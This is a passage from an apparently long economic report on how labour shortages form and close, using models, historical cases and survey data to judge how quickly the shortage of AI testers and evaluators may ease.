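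After the 2008 financial crisis, Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, revived the sceptical case, arguing that employers who complain of a skills gap often offer too little pay, insist on people who have already done the same job elsewhere, and have given up training their own staff. Some later evidence fits this. Equitable Growth's *Is there a skilled labor shortage?* describes research showing that employers relaxed their requirements between 2010 and 2014, as the job market recovered, though many of the higher requirements remained. A requirement that employers can drop when applicants become harder to find was probably not essential. IZA World of Labor's *Rethinking the skills gap* likewise suggests that the way firms set wages may matter more than workers' education.

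The economist James Bessen replied that the gap is real and that wages are evidence of it. According to Downes's summary in *Employers Aren't Just Whining*, software developers in Silicon Valley earn high pay for specialised skills, and the pay of the top tenth of American earners has risen faster than the median since the 1980s. This shows that some skills are scarce, but a sceptic can agree and still say that they simply have a high price.

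A better reply is that new engineers take years to train. *What's the Difference Between an Engineer and a Half-Priced TV*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, compares employers with ten shoppers bidding for five televisions. However high they bid, five will go without until the factory makes more. Higher pay likewise only decides which employers get the existing engineers until more are trained.

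Firms also employ fewer people when hiring is harder. Bossler and Popp (2022), in *Labor Demand on a Tight Leash*, used administrative records covering employment throughout Germany to study the effects of labour market tightness, the number of vacancies for each job seeker. They found that a 10% rise in tightness reduces firms' employment by 0.5%, or five people at a firm of 1,000. The effect is modest, but it would not exist if employers could always hire at the going wage without extra cost.

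Bradley and Collins, in *Skills Gaps*, a review for the US Congress, conclude that pay and working conditions may explain some unfilled jobs, but that some mismatch between skills and jobs certainly exists. So a firm that says it can't find AI evaluators is more believable if it has already offered better pay or conditions.

### How a shortage can last while wages rise

Kenneth Arrow and William Capron found a middle position. In their 1959 article, *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, they argued that a shortage can persist in a free market if demand keeps growing and wages take time to catch up. Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, gives the mathematics. The first equation describes how wages move:

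yearly rise in the wage = k × (posts employers want to fill − people available)

The reaction speed, k, measures how strongly employers raise pay when they have empty posts. Each rise narrows the gap, because some employers drop posts and some people enter the occupation. Meanwhile, new demand widens it. For a single occupation, the number of empty posts grows towards a limit:

limit of the gap = yearly growth in demand ÷ (k × s)

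Here s is the number of vacancies that a given pay rise removes, either because employers drop them or because new workers fill them.

Suppose demand grows by 100 posts a year. Employers raise pay by $1,000 a year for every 100 empty posts, and each $1,000 brings in ten people and makes employers drop ten posts. The number of empty posts then grows towards 500. At that point pay rises by $5,000 a year, which brings in 50 people and removes 50 posts each year, offsetting the 100 new posts. The table shows how the result changes with each input.

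| Change from the first case | Limit of the gap | Yearly pay rise at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 posts | $5,000 |
| Demand grows twice as fast | 1,000 posts | $10,000 |
| Employers raise pay twice as fast | 250 posts | $5,000 |
| Each pay rise moves half as many people and posts | 1,000 posts | $10,000 |

A shortage is large when demand grows fast, employers are slow to raise pay, and higher pay attracts few workers and eliminates few posts. All three conditions are likely in a new occupation, because demand starts from almost nothing, nobody is sure of the going rate, and most people need training before they can enter.

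In the first case, employers could fill every post at once by paying $25,000 more, so Lemieux is right that the wage is too low. But no single employer has to pay that much to outbid its rivals, and each has a reason to delay raising pay. A firm with five engineers on $100,000 that hires a sixth for $110,000 may have to raise the other five to $110,000 too, which brings the first-year cost of the hire to $160,000.

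A shortage like this also outlasts the boom that caused it. In the first case, if demand stops growing, the gap shrinks by about a fifth each year, so half the empty posts remain after three and a half years.

Pay growth is a poor guide to the size of a shortage. Arrow proved that how quickly employers react doesn't affect how fast wages eventually rise. In the first and third rows of the table, pay grows equally fast, but one shortage is twice as big. Arrow also showed that growing demand for one occupation raises wages in related occupations, even if demand for those hasn't grown, because workers move between them. Rising pay for software engineers could therefore reflect a boom in AI evaluation, or vice versa.

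Such a shortage of American engineers probably never lasted long. *Science, Technology, and Government*, published by the Mises Institute, summarises a 1957 study in which Blank and Stigler found that engineers' salaries had fallen since 1939 relative to those of doctors, lawyers and factory workers. That makes two decades of scarcity unlikely, though a comparison that starts in 1939 could miss a shorter, more recent shortage. Kuehn and Salzman conclude that economists of the period found little evidence of a classic shortage. Folk (1966), in *Starting Salaries of Engineers and Scientists*, preferred to look at starting pay, because new graduates can easily go elsewhere and employers have to compete for them. Average pay includes many people who aren't looking for another job, so it should respond more slowly to a shortage.

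### Too few graduates, then too many

In Arrow's model, people respond as soon as pay rises. But an engineering degree takes about four years, and the market may have changed by the time the students graduate. The economist Richard Freeman accounted for this delay with a cobweb model, named for the web-like zigzags it makes on a graph of supply and demand.

Suppose 1,000 engineers graduate each year and start on $80,000. Demand then jumps, and employers bid the starting salary up to $100,000. Ten more students choose engineering for each extra $1,000 in starting salary. Each extra graduate lowers the starting salary by $80. The table shows one graduating class every four years.

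| Year | Graduates | Starting salary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| 4 | 1,200 | $84,000 |
| 8 | 1,040 | $96,800 |
| 12 | 1,168 | $86,600 |
| 16 | 1,066 | $94,700 |

The market moves toward about 1,110 graduates earning $91,000, but it overshoots each time because students choose their field based on the salary when they enroll. Those who chose engineering when it paid $100,000 start work at $84,000. The swings shrink over time, but they would grow if students responded more strongly to pay.

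Freeman's *A cobweb model of the supply and starting salary of new engineers* applied this idea to the American market from 1948 to 1972. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market* (1988), repeated the analysis and extended it to 1986. Its model closely matched actual enrolment. Research spending and engineers' starting pay relative to other graduates' were among the most important influences on how many freshmen chose engineering.

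### Can students see a glut coming?

The cobweb depends on students being short-sighted. A student who can see that engineering classes are full should expect a crowded market at graduation and choose something else. If students in the example above worked this out, the number of graduates would go straight to about 1,110, with no cycle.

Ryoo and Rosen (2004) argue in *The Engineering Labor Market* that students do something like this. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* describes an earlier version of their model, which has four equations. One determines engineers' pay from the number of engineers and the demand for them. Another determines the number of new students from the pay they expect over a career, the attraction of other professions and the number who entered the previous year. A third updates the number of engineers by adding newcomers and subtracting leavers.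 The last defines career prospects as expected future earnings, with distant years counting for less.

Ryoo and Rosen fitted the model to American data under different assumptions about whether students judge by current pay alone (as in the cobweb model), past pay, future pay, or a mixture of past and future pay. The forward-looking versions fitted better. Fewer students entered engineering when they could expect many engineers to be working by the time they graduated. Enrolment was also very sensitive to career prospects.

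This is good evidence against the simplest cobweb, but it doesn't mean that students forecast well. In a workshop discussion reported by the National Academies, critics pointed out that turns in demand are the hardest thing to predict and often show up in statistics only years later. They also noted that the model leaves out immigration and fits bachelor's degrees better than doctorates, which take much longer. Researchers have found short-sighted choices in other professions, including medicine and accounting.

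American oil companies hired few petroleum engineers after the oil boom of the 1970s and early 1980s, and by about 2002 retirements had created more openings than there were graduates. Oil prices then spiked in 2008. *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets* (Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn, 2018) reports that the average starting salary for petroleum engineers, in 2014 dollars, rose from $73,711 in 2008 to $91,275 in 2009 and peaked at $99,111 in 2013. These figures come from a small survey, but pay for all petroleum engineers rose too. Universities awarded 252 bachelor's degrees in petroleum engineering in 2003 and 1,383 in 2015.

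The number of petroleum engineering degrees had already doubled, to 521, by 2008. Most of those graduates chose the subject when starting pay had barely risen for years, so some were probably anticipating the retirements that companies were warning about. But few students foresaw the fall in oil prices in 2014. When the Society of Petroleum Engineers surveyed 2015 graduates, only two-thirds had found jobs in the industry, compared with 95% the year before.

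Official forecasters did no better. The Bureau of Labor Statistics predicted falling employment for petroleum engineers through the 2008 edition of its forecasts, then predicted growth of 26% between 2012 and 2022. Employment fell from 38,500 to 35,100 in the first two years of that period.

In 2013 the head and a former head of the department at Texas A&M University warned that the job market could collapse, after the number of first-year students nationwide rose 55% in a single year. Their department and the one at the University of Texas at Austin had limited their growth, but other universities took the extra students.

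Students can anticipate slow changes, such as retirements or the number of classmates, better than sudden changes in demand, such as those caused by the oil price. People training to test AI are more likely to face the sudden kind, because demand for their work depends on what the next models can do without human help.

### When teachers are the limit

Students can respond to high pay only if somebody can teach them. In an established subject, teaching may become available quickly. Mississippi State University reinstated a petroleum engineering programme in 2014 that it had suspended in 1995, and 67 students enrolled when it had expected 25. A new occupation has no department to reopen. Employers are trying to hire the people who know the work, and much of the training consists of working beside them. AI safety research may be an example, since newcomers often need an experienced mentor.

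Suppose an occupation has 1,000 qualified people, employers want 3,000, and each qualified person can train 0.3 newcomers a year. The number of qualified people then grows by 30% a year, because the newcomers teach too. The time to close the gap is

years = ln(wanted ÷ qualified) ÷ ln((1 + trained − leaving) ÷ (1 + growth in demand))

where ln is the natural logarithm, "trained" is the number each person trains in a year, and "leaving" is the share who leave each year. With no leavers and no growth in demand, the gap closes in about four years. The other cases are much slower.

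| Trained by each person a year | Share who leave each year | Growth in demand a year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 20% | 14 |
| 0.3 | 5% | 20% | 27 |
| 0.3 | 5% | 25% | never |
| 0.4 | 5% | 20% | 9 |

A small change in either growth rate makes a big difference to the result, because the result depends on the gap between them. In the third row, the number of qualified workers grows by 25% a year and demand by 20%, so the ratio of qualified workers to demand rises by only about 4% a year.

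The number of vacancies can also rise while the shortage is easing. In the second row, empty posts increase from 2,000 at the start to about 4,900 in the ninth year, even though employers can fill a larger share of their posts every year. Vacancy counts alone can therefore be a misleading measure of whether training is working.

Demand is unlikely to grow by 20% a year for 27 years, since by then employers would want about 400,000 people. If demand in the third row stopped growing after five years, the gap would close after nine. A long shortage may therefore end as much because of slower demand as because of successful training, which is bad for people who start a course just before the slowdown.

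The example leaves out the time experts spend teaching. If every expert teaches one day a week, 1,000 experts do the work of 800, so training worsens the shortage before easing it. The example also assumes newcomers can teach after a year, which is optimistic for work that depends on judgement.

### What shortens a shortage

The quickest remedy is usually to retrain people from nearby occupations. Suppose that in the 27-year case another 500 people a year move in this way, learning on their own or from colleagues without taking up the experts' teaching time. The gap then closes in five to six years. With 250 a year, it takes about 11 years.

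Engineering has a large reserve of qualified people who work in other fields. Freeman and Salzman (2018), in their introduction to *U.S. Engineering in a Global Economy*, report that about a third of the 70,000 to 75,000 people who graduate in engineering in the United States each year take jobs outside engineering because they find those jobs more attractive. Better pay might bring some of them back. AI evaluation might similarly draw workers from nearby occupations such as software testing and data science.

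Employers can also split the job into simpler parts. The National Academies note that when engineers with doctorates are scarce, technicians may take on some of their tasks, often after extra training. This is probably the best hope for displaced workers without technical degrees, because it creates jobs that need only some of the expert's skills. But it may lower pay, and the National Academies warn that less qualified staff may make more errors and need more supervision.

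Standard tools and shorter courses let each expert train more people. With a shared test suite, for example, newcomers don't have to learn how to build their own. Raising the number each expert trains from 0.3 to 0.4 a year cuts the time in the table from 27 years to nine, and the improvement in teaching this requires could be modest. But employers may resist shorter courses if they doubt that the graduates can do the work.

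Immigration can add people who already have the training. According to a later National Academies report on engineering, the expansion of skilled temporary visas in 1990 made it possible for the number of engineers in the United States to change within about a year, without waiting for a class to graduate. Immigration can also reduce local workers' wages and employment. In *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists*, Bound, Braga and colleagues simulated what would have happened if American firms could have hired no more foreign computer scientists in 2004 than they could in 1994. Wages would have been 2.8% to 3.8% higher, and 7.0% to 13.6% more Americans would have worked in the occupation.

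Finally, employers can automate the scarce task, and high pay gives them a reason to. If software cut the number of people wanted in the first case from 3,000 to 1,500, the gap would close in about a year and a half instead of four years, but 1,500 jobs that displaced workers might have trained for would never open.

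## How long did shortages last in earlier occupations?

Employers usually fill a vacancy within weeks or months, but an occupation can be short of people for ten years or more because new vacancies keep appearing. For example, if each vacancy takes 40 days to fill, an occupation can have 1,000 vacancies throughout a decade even though employers hire 25 people a day, or about 9,000 a year.

### How long a vacancy lasts

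The average length of a vacancy depends heavily on the state of the economy. Davis and Samaniego de la Parra (2024) calculated in *Application Flows* that American vacancies lasted an average of 18.6 days in July 2009, just after the Great Recession, and 39.3 days in September 2018. In the information sector, which includes software publishers, the average for 2012 to 2017 was 40.2 days.

They also studied 7.5 million vacancies posted in those years on Dice.com, an American job site for technical occupations. Half of the advertisements for a single position came down within seven days, and the average advertisement stayed up for 9.4 days. Employers in technical fields therefore seem to collect applications for about a week and then spend about a month screening, interviewing and negotiating.

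The number of job seekers per vacancy had almost no effect on how long these advertisements stayed up. Davis and Samaniego de la Parra conclude that vacancies last longer in a strong economy because the later stages of hiring take longer. A vacancy that takes a long time to fill is therefore weak evidence that nobody qualified applied.

One in five of these advertisements drew no applications, and half drew four or fewer. But a minority drew so many that, on average, an application went to a vacancy that received 88. Many employers can therefore complain of a shortage while most applicants compete with dozens of others.

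Specialist jobs may take longer to fill, but the evidence conflicts. In *Still Searching*, a Brookings Institution study of American job advertisements, Rothwell (2014) found that advertisements for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) jobs requiring a doctorate or professional degree stayed up for 50 days on average, compared with 33 days for all non-STEM jobs. Dice (2014) reported a difference of 15 days for computer jobs in general, from the same study. But *Real-Time Demand for STEM*, by the labour market data firm Chmura, gives 2017 medians of 29.5 days for STEM jobs and 27.8 days for other jobs.

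Differences between job sites may explain some of the conflict. Employers on Dice.com pay for a fixed number of slots, so an old advertisement takes up a slot they could use for a new one. Other sites carry many advertisements that employers have stopped using. In any case, the extra wait in these figures is between two and 17 days, much shorter than the years it can take to train a specialist.

German vacancies appear to last much longer than American ones, though the two countries' figures are not comparable. A chart in *Vakanzzeit in Handwerksberufen steigt schneller als bei allen Berufen*, from Germany's federal employment agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit), shows that the average vacancy lasted 84 days in 2015 and 160 in 2024. In skilled trades, the average rose from 104 days to 224. The agency counts from the day the employer wanted someone to start until the employer withdraws the vacancy,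 so it leaves out any search before the intended start date.

Schulz (2026), in *Medianvakanzzeiten in der Statistik der gemeldeten Arbeitsstellen*, explains why the agency has decided to use the median instead of the average. Some employers forget to withdraw vacancies, and others recruit continuously and never withdraw them. In Hamburg, the average rose from 115 to 229 days between October and November 2023, while the median rose from 73 to 85. The share of vacancies older than 1,000 days has grown steadily since 2017, so some of the national rise probably reflects outdated listings.

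A long vacancy also does not mean that an occupation is growing. The agency's press release *Skilled Trades Day* (2025) links the longer vacancies in skilled trades to falling employment there.

### Computer programmers

When American companies began using computers in the 1950s, few universities taught programming, so employers had to train programmers themselves. The System Development Corporation trained thousands of them for SAGE, the US Air Force's computerised air defence system, and many later moved to private firms. IBM included training for customers' staff in the price of renting a computer until 1969, when it announced separate charges.

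Since hardly anyone had experience, employers tested for aptitude. IBM introduced its Programmer Aptitude Test in 1955, with puzzles about number series, shapes and arithmetic, and many other firms adopted it. Testing opened the occupation to people without a technical degree, and some companies picked trainees from their own clerks and punched-card operators. The scores predicted training course marks better than job performance.

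These methods produced programmers quickly, but demand grew just as fast. In March 1967 Fortune ran an article headed "Help Wanted: 50,000 Programmers", when the United States had perhaps 100,000. If both numbers were right, a third of programming jobs were unfilled more than ten years after IBM introduced its test.

Universities were slower still. Purdue opened the first American computer science department in 1962, and the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, published a model curriculum in 1968. In 1970–71, universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computing. At that rate, graduates alone would have taken 21 years to fill Fortune's 50,000 posts.

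A slump in the computer industry around 1970 reduced hiring, and complaints of a shortage returned later in the decade. By then degree courses had begun to affect the supply of workers. Universities awarded 15,121 computing degrees in 1980–81 and 42,337 in 1985–86, but only 25,159 in 1990–91. Computing students seem to have overshot demand, much as engineers do in Freeman's cobweb model.

This evidence suggests that the first shortage of programmers lasted about 15 years, and that weaker demand did at least as much as training to end it. The dates are rough because they come from employers' complaints and press estimates, which don't separate jobs that firms had the money to fill from jobs they only wished they could fill.

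The case is encouraging for displaced workers in one respect. Employers had no experienced applicants, so they accepted people from other office jobs and paid to train them. But an employer looking for AI evaluators today can choose from many software engineers, so it has less reason to train a clerk.

### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has the best-known running estimate of a shortage. ISC2, which certifies security specialists, has surveyed the field for years and published a global "workforce gap". Security Magazine's *Cybersecurity Workforce Needs to Grow 145% to Close Skills Gap* (2019) reported that the field had 2.8 million workers and needed another 4.07 million. A year earlier, a Security Magazine headline had put the gap at 2.9 million.

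The last column of the table divides the gap by the total number of people that ISC2 thought necessary.

| Year | People working in cybersecurity | Gap | Gap as a share of the total needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.8 million | 4.1 million | 59% |
| 2020 | 3.5 million | 3.1 million | 47% |
| 2021 | 4.2 million | 2.7 million | 39% |
| 2022 | 4.7 million | 3.4 million | 42% |
| 2023 | 5.5 million | 4.0 million | 42% |
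| 2024 | 5.5 million | 4.8 million | 47% |
| 2025 | not estimated | not estimated | – |

Between 2019 and 2024 the workforce almost doubled, adding about 2.7 million people. That would have closed two-thirds of the 2019 gap if the number of workers needed had stayed the same. But that number rose by more than three million, so the gap grew, although it shrank as a share of the workers needed. The figures for 2019 and 2020 imply that the profession grew by a quarter in one year. That is unlikely, so changes in the method or the sample probably affected the estimates.

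The bigger problem is that the gap can include jobs that nobody is offering. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) describes it as the number of professionals that participants say their organisations need to be properly secure, minus the number at work. Suppose a hospital employs two security specialists and their manager thinks it needs five. The gap includes the three missing specialists, but if the hospital has no money for them and has advertised no posts, someone who trained because of the gap would have no job to apply for there.

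The main reason to call ISC2's shortage estimates inflated is that they reflect the views of people working in the field, who are likely to think their own team needs more colleagues. Economists count a shortage only when employers want to hire at the current wage. ISC2 also earns money from exams and training, so it benefits if people believe jobs are plentiful.

The 2024 figures show the difference between need and demand. ISC2's *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024) estimated that the gap had grown 19% in a year to its highest level, while the workforce had grown by only 0.1%. All of the increase came from a higher estimate of how many people organisations needed. In the same year, the share of participants reporting cuts to their security budgets rose from 30% to 37%.

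In 2025 ISC2 stopped publishing its estimate of the gap, explaining that participants now cared more about particular skills than about numbers of people. About 59% reported critical or significant skills needs in their teams, up from 44% in 2024, and AI was the skill they most often lacked. Yet 34% said their team was the right size, up from 30%. As causes of their skills needs, 30% said they could not find people with the skills, 29% said they did not have the budget to hire enough people, and another 10% said they could find the right people but not afford them.

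Beginners face a hard market despite these reported needs. In 2025, 39% of participants reported a hiring freeze in cybersecurity and 24% reported layoffs. Freezes were most common at organisations with more than 10,000 staff (49%), which probably have the most capacity to train newcomers. A quarter of all participants said they lacked the time or resources to train their security staff.

AI may be making this worse. The SANS Institute (2026), which sells security training, surveyed almost 1,000 people in the field and found that AI was automating the entry-level work in which beginners used to learn. It also found that skills gaps had overtaken staff shortages. ISC2 also sells ways to improve skills, so both surveys should be read with some caution. However, the budget cuts and freezes that ISC2 reported are more credible because they could discourage people from entering the profession,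 which is against its interests.

The reported shortage has lasted at least seven years, from 2018 to the present. The shortage of experienced specialists seems to be real and is now concentrated in certain skills. There is much less evidence that employers were ever short of beginners.

### Data scientists

Data science is a more recent case, and training expanded faster. In 2011 the consultancy McKinsey forecast that the United States would be short of 140,000 to 190,000 people with deep analytical skills by 2018. A year later the Harvard Business Review called data scientist the "sexiest job of the 21st century", and employers in many industries began to advertise for data scientists.

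The job combined skills that people already had separately, mainly statistics and programming. A physicist or statistician could retrain in months through an online course, or in a year or two through a master's degree. North Carolina State University had started a master's degree in analytics in 2007, and many other universities opened similar courses during the 2010s. They could do so without waiting for a new discipline to form, as they had had to do with computer science.

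The supply of beginners in data science seems to have overtaken demand by 2019, about seven years after demand rose and perhaps four or five years after the first wave of new courses. In an essay that year, *Data science is different now*, the data scientist Vicki Boykis warned that too many newcomers were competing for too few junior posts. Employers often needed people to clean data and maintain software more than they needed more people to build models.

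Pay shows a similar pattern in the years that followed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 106,000 data scientists in May 2021 and 193,000 in May 2023, though some of that growth probably came from firms retitling analysts as data scientists. The median salary rose by 7%, from $100,910 to $108,020, while the median for all American workers rose by 5%. Employment grew by about four-fifths, but pay barely rose relative to that of other workers, as would happen if the supply of people kept up with demand. Data scientists were still paid far more than most workers.

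AI evaluation resembles data science more than early programming, because it also combines existing skills. If its job market develops the same way, experienced people will find work easily for a decade or so, but someone who enrols in a course after hearing about the shortage may graduate to find many others competing for the same jobs.

### How long occupations stay on official lists

Government lists of occupations in shortage cover many more cases. Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, rates about 1,000 occupations each year. Its *2025 Occupation Shortage List* (2025) reports that 293 of 1,022 occupations, or 29%, were in national shortage. The share had risen from 22% in 2021 to 36% in 2023 before falling to that level. It fell again to 27% in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Number of Australian occupations with workforce shortages declines* (2026).

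Of the roughly 225 occupations in shortage in 2021, 139, or about three in five, stayed in shortage on every annual list through 2025. Many of these shortages probably lasted longer, but the lists don't show how old they were in 2021.

Shortages have ended faster recently. Of the 333 occupations in shortage in 2024, 69 (about one in five) had left the list a year later. At that rate, half of the shortages on any list would end within three years. But demand for workers was falling. The agency's index of online vacancies fell by 23% between June 2023 and June 2025, and the share of recruiting employers who reported difficulty fell from 55% to 44% in the second year. Slower hiring probably ended many shortages before enough workers could be trained.

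The length of training doesn't fully explain which shortages persist. Just over half of the 139 persistent shortages were among technicians and trades workers, such as carpenters and diesel technicians, and another 37% were among professionals. None were among clerical, sales or labouring occupations. In 2025, 43% of occupations that typically require a vocational certificate were in shortage, compared with 31% of those that require a degree.

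Shortages in technology jobs started and ended more quickly. Information Age's *Only six tech jobs now face worker shortages in Australia* (2026) reports that software engineers were in shortage from 2021 to 2024. ICT project managers have not been in shortage since 2021, and database administrators have not been since 2022. In 2026 the agency also removed ICT test analysts, a category that includes software testers and automation test engineers, from its shortage list. The number of technology occupations in shortage fell from seven to six, and Australia's technology industry shrank for the first time.

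Cybersecurity engineers left the shortage list in 2026, while penetration testers, who carry out authorised attacks to find weaknesses, joined it. Cybersecurity architects, specialists in cyber governance, risk and compliance, and cloud engineers have all been in shortage for at least six years. A single figure for the cybersecurity shortage hides these differences, and a single figure for an AI evaluation shortage might do the same.

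Figures from Bitkom, which represents technology companies, show a longer shortage in Germany. Bitkom estimated that the country was short of about 109,000 IT specialists in 2025, according to Euro Security's *The IT job market in 2025* (2026). That was below the 2023 record but still the fourth-highest figure since the survey began in 2009, even though some firms were cutting jobs. Bitkom's members have an interest in a larger supply of IT workers.

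Official shortage lists are also open to influence, because listing an occupation can bring benefits. Australia's list affects skilled migration and apprenticeship incentives. In Britain, the Migration Advisory Committee's *Temporary Shortage List* (2026) advises on which middle-skilled occupations should get time-limited access to foreign workers. Employers who want that access have a reason to report difficulty hiring.

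The definition is also a problem. Jobs and Skills Australia counts an occupation as in shortage when employers have considerable difficulty filling posts at current pay and conditions, but it also found that employers rarely adjust wages to fill vacancies (Jobs and Skills Australia, 2023). An occupation could therefore stay on the list for years because its employers keep offering too little pay, which is Lemieux's objection to the word "shortage". The same behaviour fits Arrow and Capron's account, in which slow pay rises make a shortage last.

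The agency's explanation is especially relevant to people changing careers. It found that the most common cause of shortages was a "suitability gap", where enough qualified people apply but employers consider them unsuitable, often because they lack work experience. The second was a lack of people in training. Human Resources Director's *Global skill shortages persist as youth unemployment climbs* (2026) describes a similar combination in the richer countries of the OECD, where technology, health and education jobs remain hard to fill while unemployment among young adults has reached decade highs in 18 countries. More courses won't close a suitability gap if employers are rejecting graduates for lack of work experience.

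### Pay as a sign of scarcity

Pay can be used to check employers' complaints of shortages, since firms that badly need a skill should be willing to pay extra for it. The broadest evidence is the pay premium that Autor and colleagues found for new job titles in the American surveys of 2011 to 2023. The table shows this premium relative to similar workers whose job titles existed in 1970. It is measured in log points, which are close to percentages when the numbers are small.

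| Titles added in | All new titles | Titles linked to technology | Other new titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2000 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 1970–1980 | −0.8 | about 0 | −1.3 |

Measured from the middle of each period in the table, the newest titles were about eight years old when the surveys took place, and the next group about 27. The premium for technology-linked titles is 5.2 log points smaller in the older group. If the premium fades with age, this difference implies that it halves roughly every 15 years. Scarcity would then affect pay for much longer than a vacancy lasts, and for about as long as the first shortage of programmers lasted.

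That calculation treats groups of different occupations as if they were one occupation at different ages. A title from 1975 might pay no premium in 2015 while a title from 2010 pays 9%. The older title may have paid 9% when it was new and lost it gradually, or it may never have paid a premium. A 2015 survey would give the same result either way. Researchers would need to know what the older title paid when it was new, but the survey answers that Autor and colleagues used go back only to 2011.

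Autor and colleagues think fading is the likelier explanation, but their figures for 1950 give some reason for doubt. In that year, titles at most 20 years old paid only 1.4 log points more than older ones, and those linked to technology paid 2.2 more. In the recent surveys, titles of about the same age paid 4.7 log points more, and those linked to technology paid 9.1 more. The premium for new titles may therefore have grown over time, in which case the table exaggerates how fast an occupation loses its premium. The comparison is shaky, because the 1950 census recorded earnings badly and pay differences of all kinds had narrowed during the 1940s.

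A pay premium could fade because more people learn the skill or because employers want it less, and the figures from Autor and colleagues can't separate the two. Research on technologies in job advertisements, which NBER summarises alongside theirs, suggests the first explanation, because a technology's presence in the labour market keeps growing for about 35 years. If pay falls while employers want more people, the skill is probably spreading. But that research counts jobs that mention a technology, and a particular job title can disappear long before the technology does.

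A pay premium can also persist after a shortage ends. If people must study for two years to enter an occupation, employers may have to pay extra indefinitely to make the study worthwhile, even when every post is full. The disappearance of a premium is still good evidence that a skill is no longer scarce.

People who enter a new occupation early may keep some of the benefit. Autor and colleagues followed workers from 1940 to 1950 and found that those who had held a new job title in 1940 earned about 1% more ten years later than similar workers, whether or not they still did new work. That gain is small, and people who moved into new work early may have been more capable to begin with, so the pay premium that attracts someone to a course is a poor guide to what they will earn ten years later.

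## How fast is the shortage of AI testers and evaluators closing?

Some kinds of testing work have no obvious shortage. The estimated number of software testers in the United States fell between 2024 and 2025, and Australia took them off its shortage list in 2026. AI trainers seem plentiful too, since thousands of professionals sign up for projects that can end within days. Complaints of a shortage are mostly about engineers who can evaluate AI systems, auditors who understand both AI and the law, and experienced safety researchers.

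Pay and employers' own reports are better evidence for judging these complaints than the time a vacancy stays open. Vacancy times help little because employers hire more slowly in a strong economy whether or not qualified people apply.

### What employers pay for AI skills

In *New Skills, Higher Pay?*, Koll, Li and Tavares (2026) studied 53 million American job advertisements that stated a wage, from 2020 to 2024. They counted a skill as new if less than 1% of all the advertisements that listed it appeared in 2010 and 2011. They had ChatGPT sort the new skills into those for building AI tools, those for using AI tools, and the rest.

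The table shows how much more pay employers offered when an advertisement listed a new skill of each type. Both columns compare advertisements from the same employer in the same year that list the same number of skills. The first adjusts separately for occupation and county. The second compares only jobs in the same industry, occupation and county.

| New skill in the advertisement | Extra pay | Extra pay, strictest comparison |
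|---|---|---|
| Building AI tools | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Using AI tools | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Any other new skill | 2.9% | 1.6% |

An engineer who writes evaluations would probably fall in the first row, and a clerk who checks contracts drafted by AI would fall in the second at best. A 4% premium on a $45,000 salary is $1,800 a year. At that rate, it would take 50 years to recover the wages lost during two years of unpaid training, but about a year to recover those lost during two weeks of it. A software tester on the median salary of $104,300 who learned to build AI tools might gain $6,000 to $9,600 a year, if the average premium applies to testers.

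These premiums could overstate or understate the shortage. Employers may list AI skills mostly for their more senior posts, in which case some of the extra pay rewards seniority. But if a shortage raised pay for every data scientist in a county, the premiums would not reflect it, because they measure only pay differences within the occupation. The figures also pool five years of advertisements, so they show that AI skills were scarce but not whether they were becoming less so.

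Koll and colleagues also looked at new job titles, meaning those that were rare in advertisements before 2011. Jobs with a new title but no new skills paid 0.3% less than jobs with an old one. Jobs with a new title and a new skill paid about 3.5% more, compared with 2.2% more for jobs with an old title and a new skill. An employer who only renames a proofreader "AI Quality Reviewer" is therefore unlikely to pay more.

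This seems to contradict the 5% premium that Autor and colleagues found for the newest titles. But they did not separate titles from skills, so the premium may come from the new skills that many new titles require.

### What British employers report

The evidence on whether hiring has become easier comes mainly from Britain. In January 2025, the consultancy Gardiner & Theobald sent questions to 3,940 organisations for its *AI Labour Market Survey 2025*, carried out for the government's science department, DSIT. Only 119 replied, about the same number as in a 2020 survey. Two-thirds of the respondents sell AI products, and 93% have fewer than 250 staff. The consultancy also held 20 interviews.

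The share of employers with at least one hard-to-fill AI vacancy fell from 69% in 2020 to 35% in 2025. Among employers who gave a reason for the difficulty, the share citing a lack of technical skills fell from 65% to 30%. Gardiner & Theobald conclude that education for AI jobs has improved dramatically.

The data don't support a conclusion that strong. Only 66 organisations answered the question about hard-to-fill vacancies, and the answers are inconsistent. The reported 35% would be 23 of those 66 organisations, or 42 of all 119, yet 64 gave reasons for having trouble. The drop of 34 percentage points would be too large to be chance if the samples were random, but they weren't, because organisations chose whether to take part. Ready-made language models may also have reduced the expertise employers need for some AI jobs since 2020.

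Of the 64 organisations, 39 blamed a lack of suitable candidates, 24 competition from other employers, 20 a lack of work experience and 16 pay demands that were too high. None chose "not offering training". This is consistent with Peter Cappelli's criticism that employers complain of a skills gap after giving up training.

The vacancies that remained hard to fill were mostly senior. Specialist roles made up 44% of them, leadership roles 42%, and roles not mainly about AI 14%. Interviewees said they particularly struggled to find senior people with hands-on experience.

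An employer can want its staff to know more without having a post to fill, as the cybersecurity surveys showed. Unfilled posts are therefore not necessarily the reason that 97% of the organisations named at least one gap in the skills available, and 28% said technical shortages had affected their ability to meet business goals.

A weaker economy may also have made hiring easier. CIPD, the professional body for human resources, reported in *Labour Market Outlook Autumn 2025* (2025) that hard-to-fill vacancies had decreased among British employers in general. But demand for AI skills was rising in Britain while total vacancies fell by 6.6% in a year, according to the consultancy PwC's *AI hiring and wages in UK surge as they outpace jobs market*. Although PwC sells advice on AI, its figures come from Lightcast's data on job advertisements. Its chief technology officer says that AI jobs are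 still a fairly small part of the market.

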